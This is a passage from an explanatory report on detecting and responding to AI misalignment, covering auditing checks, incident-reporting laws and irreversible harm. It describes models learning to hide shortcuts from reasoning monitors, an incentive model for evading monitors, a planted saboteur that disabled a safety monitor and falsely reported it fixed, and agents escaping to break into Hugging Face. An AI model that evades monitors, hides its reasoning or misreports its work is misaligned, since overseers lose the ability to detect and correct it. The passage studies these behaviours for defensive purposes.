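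If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have thought it succeeded. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

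Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers a theoretical explanation. Suppose that breaking a safety rule earns a model an extra reward g during training, and that a monitor notices with probability q and imposes a penalty z. Breaking the rule pays on average if

g > q × z

If g is 10 and z is 50, breaking a rule raises the model's expected reward whenever the monitor notices less than 20 percent of violations. Training can then reward the model for getting better at avoiding the monitor, so that more training makes it less safe. A better monitor raises q and helps for a while, but Baum sees this as a cat-and-mouse game in which even one loss for developers may be too many. He also doubts that separate alignment training is enough, because a model that can tell it apart from training on ordinary tasks may learn to follow safety rules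 only during alignment training.

By the reply's argument, training on something that resembles the tests can still be worthwhile if it raises a by enough to make up for the damage to the test. With a = 0.02, m = 0.01 and f = 0.1, a passing model has a 35 percent chance of being misaligned. If training on the test made it useless but raised a to 0.8, the risk would fall to 20 percent. An improvement that large would be remarkable, and the developer could no longer use this test to find out whether it had happened.

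The safest course is to keep some audits out of training and not use their results to choose the next change. Even a held-out audit loses some of its value if the developer keeps adjusting the training until a model passes. Bowman suggests adding new checks late in the process, especially after many rounds. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all his proposed checks could plausibly rewind and retrain thousands of times without weakening them much, while one with only two or three checks might get into trouble after a handful of rounds. Nobody has measured either number, and Bowman says it will be hard to be confident about the higher one.

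### Whether the checks fail together

Bowman's main answer to all this is to use many different checks. He doesn't trust any single method, but he expects half a dozen good ones to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI system. If each of six checks misses 40 percent of misaligned models and the misses are independent, about 0.4 percent (0.4⁶) get past all six. With a = 0.2 and f = 0.1, about 2 percent of the passing models would be misaligned.

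Suppose that 5 percent of misaligned models have an ability that lets them pass all six checks. Then m is at least 0.05 no matter how many more checks of the same kind the developer adds, and about 19 percent of the passing models are misaligned. So the plan's value depends less on the average quality of the checks than on how often they fail together.

Bowman thinks a model at human-expert level is unlikely to have this ability. To evade detection entirely, a model would have to act harmfully without any sign of it in its written reasoning or in the internal activity that researchers can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities from the many artificial ones its testers had set up. If models continued to develop as they had until 2025, it would have to do this with little more unwritten reasoning than 2025 models could do, while people regularly checked samples of its work.

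Some of these obstacles have become smaller since he wrote. Models now often recognize tests, and AISI's experiments showed that the newest models can solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Either ability could defeat several checks at once. A model that recognizes tests can behave well in all of them, whether a person or a program runs them. A model that can plan without writing anything down weakens every check that relies on its written reasoning. Tools that read a model's internal activity may still work, so they have become more important to the plan.

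Bowman recommends having researchers who know every check build a misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. If they succeed, the checks are inadequate, but if they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because they can try only a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

A developer could also directly measure how much the checks depend on one another by planting a fault in a model, training the model to pass one check, and seeing how much worse the other checks become at finding the fault. If they became much worse, the checks would not be independent.

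Bowman accepts that some discoveries should stop the cycle. One example is a model whose internal activity shows it working out how to get past several behavioral tests. Another is a model that misbehaves in a staged situation while the tools that read its internal activity detect nothing. Simply retraining such a model would be a mistake, because the developer could no longer rely on the same checks to tell whether the retraining had worked.

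### How often auditors find planted misalignment

To estimate m, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In an early experiment at Anthropic in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal of getting high ratings from the system that scored it during training. Bowman cites the experiment to support his view that detection is feasible.

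In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic later gave the same model to an automated auditor. A single agent found the hidden goal 13 percent of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Another agent, built to hold hundreds of conversations with a model, brought out seven of ten planted behaviors, although a person had to read its many suspicious transcripts. The researchers had used the hidden-goal test while developing the first agent, so its success rates on that test may be too high.

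In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An automated tool ran about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, as the auditor, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

He got all five right. One saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, so that the monitor no longer detected anything, and reported that the problem was fixed. Without Bowman, the tool would have identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but averages and summaries of thousands of conversations obscured them.

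The result is encouraging, but the task was rather easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Three successes also provide little evidence about m. A method that misses 63 percent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. To be 95 percent confident that m is below 0.01, a developer would need to catch about 300 planted faults in a row, and those faults would have to resemble the ones that might arise by accident.

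*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and harder collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in political discussions or giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each of the 56 and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

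With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The most useful extra tool, which had another model write many different text openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0 percent. The hardest models had learned their behavior from example conversations and were then penalized for confessing it. For these models, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across all tools.

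The results also bear on whether different checks have different weaknesses. By talking to the model, the agent found a hidden concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When it also had summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool, it found the concern for animals in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing in 41. A developer could therefore catch more by running separate audits with and without Petri and combining the results. Bowman's plan, however, depends on the checks failing separately on the hardest models, and on those models nine of the twelve extra tools made the agent less successful, while none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

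We can't put these rates directly into the formula. The agent had to name the behavior, while a real auditor may only need to notice that something is wrong. But the agent also knew there was something to find, unlike a real auditor. The planted behaviors may be easier to detect than natural ones, and a stronger auditor might do much better than Haiku 4.5. If audits of a new model did miss 78 percent of misaligned cases, as the agent did with the hardest models, then with a = 0.2 and f = 0.1 about 78 percent of passing models would be misaligned, compared with 80 percent of models before any audit.

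After release, people can also look for misalignment in the model's work. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested this on the kind of work Bowman expects early AGI systems to take over. Human auditors read complete records of research projects, some of which contained planted sabotage. Out of 155 opportunities to identify a particular act of sabotage, they missed it 114 times, partly identified it 14 times and fully identified it 27 times. Their final estimates of how likely a project was to contain sabotage were barely higher for the sabotaged projects than for the honest ones.

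Finding one flaw didn't reliably lead auditors to the rest. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one major act of sabotage and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major acts. A developer who catches such a model can rewind it, but still has to recheck everything the model worked on. At Anthropic, that could include the next model's training data and audits, because the company uses Claude models to help with both.

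## How quickly governments can respond

Developers carry out the audits, rollbacks and shutdowns described so far. A government can order a company to act, or warn other companies that have the same weakness, but only once it knows about the problem. It can then move fast. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline about a day after Amazon called American officials, but that depended on Amazon deciding to call. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have therefore written rules that require developers to report serious incidents themselves.

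### Reporting deadlines

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers don't have to sign the Code, but those who don't must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*). The European Commission's powers to enforce these rules, including the power to recall a model, began on August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

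California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table gives the deadlines for a developer's first report.

| Rule | Incident | Clock starts when the developer | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
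| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | becomes aware of it | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | becomes aware of it | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Other serious harm | becomes aware of it | up to 15 days | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | discovers it | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | establishes it, or has facts that support a reasonable belief in it | 72 hours | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
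| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the risk | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

The state deadlines come from California's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, and New York's, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). In the EU, the two-day deadline also applies when a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

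California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths and injuries that result from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from losing control of a model. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's final version adopts some of California's key definitions.

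Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, so it could have been reportable in California only under the clause on deception, and it's debatable whether that clause applied. Under the EU Code, the break-in would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

All these deadlines run from when the developer knows or suspects something, so none of them limits how long detection takes. OpenAI recognized its part in the break-in nine days after its agents first took data, and disclosed it publicly the next day, sooner than any of the ordinary deadlines would have required. Detecting the theft immediately would have saved about nine days, while a stricter deadline would have saved almost no time.

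A reporting deadline that starts at discovery may give a company a reason not to look closely, since it can't be late in reporting what it hasn't found. New York's wording makes this kind of avoidance harder, because the deadline starts once a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In the EU, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cites the Commission's statement that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that whether this will hold in practice remains to be seen.

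Both states' reporting provisions require the agency that receives developers' reports to review them, but set no comparable deadline for doing so. The agency may share a report with other parts of government, but these provisions don't require it to warn other developers. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so another company with the same weakness can't get them that way.

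### What a report after several days can still achieve

The formula for harm that doubles roughly estimates how much an incident can grow before a report arrives. The table uses illustrative doubling times, assumes that nobody contains the incident in the meantime, and leaves out the time before discovery.

| Report arrives after | Doubling every 6 hours | Doubling every day | Doubling every week |
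|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 16 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 days | 256 times | 4 times | 1.2 times |
| 72 hours | 4,096 times | 8 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 days | 1 million times | 32 times | 1.6 times |
| 15 days | over a quintillion times | 32,768 times | 4.4 times |

The largest figure could not occur, because the harm would have reached every possible victim long before then. If harm doubles every week, even the 15-day deadline leaves the government time to contain some of it. If harm doubles every six hours, the 72-hour deadline is too long, and the 24-hour deadline helps only if officials can act almost at once.

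Officials will also find fast incidents the hardest to understand. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. According to the theory, when the parts of a complex system depend closely on one another, failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and there is little time to notice and correct them. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents regular, because companies are adding agents to systems that are already complex and closely connected.

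The developer, its customers and the cloud companies therefore have to contain a fast incident themselves, using authority given to them beforehand. Many are not ready. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

A report that arrives several days after an incident is much more useful for preventing the same incident elsewhere than for containing the original. Suppose ten companies test their agents in environments with the same flaw, and at each company there is a 2 percent chance per day that agents will escape. After the first escape, if no warning is given, an average of about 7.5 of the other nine companies will have one within 90 days. If the first company reports within 72 hours, and it takes three more days to pass on the warning and repair the flaw, the average falls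 to about one. If the company takes 15 days to report, the average is about 2.7.

So the 15-day deadline would still prevent almost five of the 7.5 escapes if the agency passes on the warning, which neither state requires it to do. Developers can also warn one another directly. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

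### What organizations do after an incident

There is more evidence on how organizations respond than on how fast. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article per entry. The language model GPT-5-mini listed the responses that each article reported, which left 6,893 entries to classify.

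The researchers started from an existing list of safety measures in four categories: governance, technical security, day-to-day operations and transparency. Some responses to real incidents didn't fit these categories well, so the researchers added four more: restricting the system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. The eight categories contain 32 types of response. The table gives the lowest and highest share across the three databases, and one incident can appear in several rows.

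| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | 30–43% |
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or commercial limits, such as removal from an app store | 13–16% |
| Denying or avoiding responsibility | 3–4% |

Investigation was the most common single type of response in all three databases (the row for courts, police and regulators combines two types). Restricting the system, the category closest to containment, appeared in at most a quarter of the entries. That probably understates how often companies contain incidents, because newspapers are more likely to report a lawsuit than an engineer's repair. The articles also include promises that may not have been kept, and the same incident can appear in more than one database. Popchanovska and colleagues did not measure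 whether the responses worked.

In one of their cases, a regulator acted before it had finished investigating. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data at once and gave it 20 days to report the steps it had taken. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, fixed several of the problems and resumed the service that spring, while the investigation continued. The authority could do this because it already had the legal power to impose a temporary limit and OpenAI could block one country without withdrawing ChatGPT everywhere.

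### China's four phases

China has added AI incidents to its existing emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law, and Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for those phases.

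During prevention and preparedness, developers plan safeguards and set up a channel for contacting the authorities. During monitoring and early warning, they test models for dangerous abilities and watch for suspicious requests, while cloud companies look for models copying themselves. Response and rescue means cutting off access to the model or to the computers it runs on, and reporting the incident. During recovery and reconstruction, the developer investigates the causes without punishing the people involved, so that they speak openly, and then corrects its plans.

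These phases resemble the reactive cycle, but Zhang and colleagues' main proposal concerns prediction. They want China to require developers to have frontier safety policies like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Developers there must already register public chatbots and pass a safety assessment before release. The regulator could also require such a policy and tests for catastrophic risks.

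The strongest reason to make this a legal duty is that companies have not reliably kept voluntary promises. Twenty companies agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, but Zhang and colleagues count eight that had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

A safety policy can speed up the response to a danger its writers foresaw, because nobody has to invent the safeguards during the crisis. Zhang and colleagues concede that it may do less against the most novel threats and that it mainly serves the first two phases. They compare their aim to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes. A government that wants to respond faster to surprises also needs the equivalent of fire escapes, such as an agreement with cloud companies about who may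 switch off which computers.

China's response system had a small test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through companies and local governments. In February, a government vulnerability database published a warning that attackers could take over the agent. In March, the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand its users and delete emails or important data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Responding over several weeks was adequate for a risk that grew as more offices installed the program, but it is little evidence of how the same agencies would handle an attack that spreads overnight.

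Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through an imagined emergency. No government appears to have published an exercise that timed its response to an AI incident. Such an exercise could measure how long a report takes to reach someone who can act on it, how long that person takes to decide and how long the company takes to comply. The order against Fable 5 suggests that compliance alone can take more than four hours, even when the company cooperates.

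### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

National reporting rules don't help much when an incident begins in another country. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). China's state news agency said only that the two sides had discussed AI issues. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

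According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), American officials announced plans for the line before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Two months later, the line was still only a plan. On November 17, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

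The line's usefulness will depend on those details. If an agent escaped from an American company and began breaking into Chinese hospitals, a call within an hour could help the hospitals block it and keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But the American government can't warn Beijing until it knows about the escape, and under the state laws it may not hear from the company for days. Each side would also have to believe the other, even though a government that had ordered an attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident.

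### Reports that improve forecasts

Incident reports can also improve prediction by helping to build a record of past events, which forecasters of serious AI harm still lack. News stories are a poor substitute because they miss most of what happens inside companies. Both state laws require developers to say whether an incident involved internal use of a model. New York will also require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

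At first, the incident record will support only rough estimates. If developers report five incidents in a year, the underlying rate could be from about two to twelve a year. With 50 reports, the range is proportionally narrower, at about 37 to 66. Even then, the rate for last year's models may not hold for next year's.

The causes of incidents are probably more useful to testers than the number of incidents. If a report shows that an agent deletes backups when a disk is almost full, every other developer can add nearly full disks to its tests. The EU requires reports to include a timeline, the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which is the information testers need. The Commission also wants developers to keep relevant records before an incident happens, because its early signs are easily lost or overwritten. These records would also help developers detect the next incident sooner.

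Testers may see little of the incident information reported to California and New York. California's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, and New York's a year later, and both will contain only anonymized totals and general findings. The agencies must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Withholding details is sensible while a flaw remains unrepaired, but developers won't learn what to test from a count of incidents without their causes.

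The state laws also leave out most near misses. Companies usually don't have to report an agent that escapes and harms nobody, although the escape may reveal the same flaw that later causes a death. If governments collected reports of near misses too, perhaps with a longer deadline and a promise not to punish the company, testers would have many more cases to learn from before anyone was hurt.

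## Harms that cannot be undone

Reports of near misses help people avoid the next accident, but that is little use if the first accident is the worst one. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Even an hour of lost service never comes back. For practical purposes, a harm is irreversible if people can no longer undo it or adequately make up for it.

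By that standard, reaction can come too late in four ways. The harm may be mass death. Something dangerous, such as a recipe for a weapon or a stolen model, may have spread too widely for anyone to contain. Society may have become too dependent on a technology to give it up. Or people may have lost control so slowly that no single event alarmed anyone.

### Death, leaks and dependence

Nobody can reverse a death, and compensation can only help the survivors. A fast reaction can still limit the number of deaths, unless most of the damage happens before the first warning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes an engineered virus with a long latency and high mortality. Suppose carriers infect others before they feel ill, the number of infected people doubles every three days, and the first symptoms appear after 30 days. By then, one infection has become 1,024. Faster reporting by hospitals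 couldn't have prevented these infections, because hospitals had no patients to report until symptoms appeared.

Bostrom also gives an example of knowledge that nobody could take back. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work, although scientists suspected that a similar change could make human smallpox deadlier. A model that reveals a dangerous method creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who steals the model's weights can ask it for any number of methods, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy, just as it cannot recall open weights. The theft may harm nobody for months, so there may still be time to prevent the harm even though the theft cannot be undone.

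Dependence on a technology can make its harms hard to undo even when it can still be switched off. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. An outage of a widely used AI model is already disruptive enough to make a developer hesitate over an uncertain alarm. With enough dependence, the disruption could be too great to accept even when everyone agrees that the harm is real.

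*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes pressures that could make AI hard to give up. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to companies that delegate more to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they also have less reason to learn it. Suppose a country's hospitals stop training radiologists because an AI system reads the scans, and ten years later they discover that it misses a certain tumor. The hospitals can switch the system off in a minute, but they will need years to train enough people to replace it. To be able to stop using it sooner, they would have had to pay some radiologists to stay in practice, with little visible benefit until the fault appeared.

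Collingridge advised favoring decisions that remain easy to correct. People can follow this advice by noticing that the last radiologists are about to retire, without having to predict the missed tumor.

### Losing control without an alarm

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about a broader loss of human influence. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, these reasons to serve people would weaken even if no laws changed. The paper compares this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

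People as a whole could lose influence even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent or defining event causes this kind of loss. That makes it hard to say when the detection delay would begin.

The usual statistics might also look good. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment in which the economy grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve, while people have less and less say in any of it. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline, and so could a society that compares each year with the one before.

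Correcting the problem may also make people more dependent on the state. If a government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, those people keep an income but come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's influence over the economy then depends entirely on their influence over the state.

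*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Many populations have won back rights from dictators, so losing influence isn't necessarily permanent. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even the worst governments of the past needed people to run them, and an AI-run state might not. This is plausible only if AI can replace people in almost every important role, including in the police and the army.

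*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while employers still needed people for much of their work, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The evidence so far is mostly historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, suggests an intermediate stage that might be easier to observe. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. These teams' work may be cheaper or better but reflect human values less well.

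Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that long-term studies and time-series forecasts might reveal disempowerment before its worse effects arrive. But a measurement prompts action only if people know what level is dangerous, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question.

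Uncertainty about where danger begins can itself prevent action. Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate negotiations, in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, although the players understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

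### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out how to think about irreversible choices, mainly for decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one analysis in 1974. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. The owner of a piece of land can develop it now or wait. Development is permanent, and nobody will know until the second period whether the land would have been worth more untouched. Let D be the second-period value of developed land and K its value if the owner keeps it as it is. An owner who waits and learns can choose the better of the two each time. One who decides in advance can only choose the better average. The difference is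 the option value:

option value = average of max(D, K) − max(average of D, average of K)

The value of having more information before deciding is never negative, because an informed owner can always do what an uninformed owner would have done, and will sometimes do better. Analysts who replace uncertain benefits with their averages leave this value out. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have done this. Henry showed that using averages in this way leads to irreversible decisions more often than is best, even for people who don't mind risk.

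According to the OECD, waiting has option value only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

A small example shows how this works for an AI model. Suppose a safe model earns 10 per period for two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that the model is harmful, in which case it costs 20 in its first period of use. If the developer can then withdraw it and end the harm, releasing it immediately is worth

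0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × 20 = 16

If the developer instead spends the first period on a perfect test, it earns nothing in that period and releases only safe models in the second, which is worth

0.9 × 10 = 9

So the developer should release now and rely on reaction. Now suppose that a harmful model also does lasting damage worth 200, which withdrawal can't undo. Releasing now is worth

0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × (20 + 200) = −4

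while waiting for the perfect test is still worth 9. But if the test catches only half of the harmful models, there is a 5 percent chance that the developer releases one anyway, and waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × (20 + 200) = −2

The best choice is then never to release the model, which is worth 0.

| | Release now | Wait for a perfect test | Wait for a test that catches half | Never release |
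|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal ends the harm | 16 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Lasting harm of 200 | −4 | 9 | −2 | 0 |

When withdrawing a model ends the harm, a weak test is worth almost as much as a perfect one. With lasting harm of 200, waiting for the test is better than never releasing only if the test catches at least 59 percent of harmful models. With lasting harm of 2,000, it has to catch about 96 percent. So developers need the most accurate predictions for the most destructive failures, and they tend to have the least data on those.

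The example also shows why a positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. In the top row, a developer who waited without learning anything would release the model anyway and expect to gain 7. The perfect test raises this to 9, so the information is worth 2, but releasing immediately is worth 16. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing these two quantities. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, because irreversibility only lowers its benefits, which people should weigh against its costs as usual.

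### When only use brings information

So far, the developer has learned about the model by testing it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, because the information doesn't depend on going ahead. In their example, biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down. But sometimes only the risky action provides the information. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast. This is dependent learning, and it strengthens the case for taking the risky action on at least a small scale.

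Many faults of AI models come to light only in use, and staged release is the equivalent of an exploratory well. Suppose the developer in the example first serves 1 percent of users, and that this trial reveals any harmful model. If all the harm is proportional to the number of users, the trial is worth

0.9 × (0.1 + 10) − 0.1 × (0.2 + 2) = 8.9

That is nearly as good as the perfect test and much better than the one that catches half. But if a single user is enough to cause all the lasting harm, for example by copying and publishing a dangerous recipe, the trial is worth

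0.9 × (0.1 + 10) − 0.1 × (0.2 + 200) = −10.9

A small trial protects against irreversible harm only if making the trial smaller also reduces the harm. That is true of ruined backups, but not of stolen weights or a pathogen that spreads by itself. In those cases, a small trial is even worse than releasing the model to everybody immediately, because the developer takes almost the whole risk and gives up most of the first period's earnings.

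### Bostrom's case against trial and error

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. For such risks, he considers the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience "unworkable", because the catastrophe would leave either no one to learn from it or no way to recover. He therefore wants people to foresee new threats and take decisive preventive action, even when that requires large moral and economic sacrifices. Even Wildavsky, who generally favored reaction, made an exception for very large harms.

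Bostrom adds that people's habits and institutions developed in response to disasters that humanity survived, such as epidemics, earthquakes and world wars. People may therefore have learned to expect a second chance.

Bostrom's argument is true almost by definition for the final catastrophe. It is less conclusive about the years before it, because people can learn from smaller events of the same kind. He notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the risk of large ones. Developers also learned something about how a more dangerous escape might begin from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But Bostrom thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent, and a small accident may not resemble the large one closely enough to help.

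A bigger difficulty is that his alternative depends on foresight, which he knows is incomplete. His list of possible catastrophes includes a category for things nobody has thought of, and he says it would be foolish to assume the rest of the list is complete. He gives a strong reason why reaction can't manage these risks, but he doesn't show that prediction can manage them.

Prediction can sometimes rule out an irreversible harm in advance. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists had well-tested laws they could use to calculate that this was physically impossible. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a trained model will do.

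### The price of delay

Waiting can cause irreversible losses too. If a model would speed up the search for a cancer drug, some patients may die during a year of extra testing, and no later release will help them. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay often reduces the total benefit and sometimes misses an opportunity altogether. Delay can be the better choice only if people expect to know more later or expect the action to become more beneficial.

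In the example with lasting harm, waiting for a perfect test is 13 better than releasing the model now. If the delay caused a permanent loss of more than 13, the developer should release the model immediately. Governments face the same problem when they decide whether to regulate. *Radical Optionality*, which discusses how to govern AI under deep uncertainty, warns that uncertainty makes it tempting to delay action but that delay also carries risks.

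Bostrom's best answer is that extinction would be a much larger loss than delay. A year's delay loses roughly a year of benefits, whereas extinction ends all later benefits, including those for people not yet born. He acknowledges that how much this matters depends on how heavily one discounts the future. His answer is a good argument for a delay that makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely, but it is weak if nobody learns anything or improves defenses during the delay.

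### Keeping harm recoverable

Narayanan and Kapoor think that society can keep most AI harms recoverable without restricting who has powerful models. They distinguish a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights, from the harm that may follow. They use "resilience" to mean making harm less likely after a shock and less severe when it happens.

Controlling access to materials is a serious reply to the problem of leaked knowledge, because somebody who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and tracking access to dangerous materials. Suppose that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting usable instructions and, independently, a 50 percent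 chance of getting the materials, which makes the chance of getting both 5 percent. If a leaked model raised the first chance to 50 percent, better checks that cut the second to 10 percent would bring the chance of getting both back to 5 percent, even though the knowledge would still be out.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread over the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed repairs faster. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been freely available for years and have become important tools for defenders. They admit that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds brought down major websites. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

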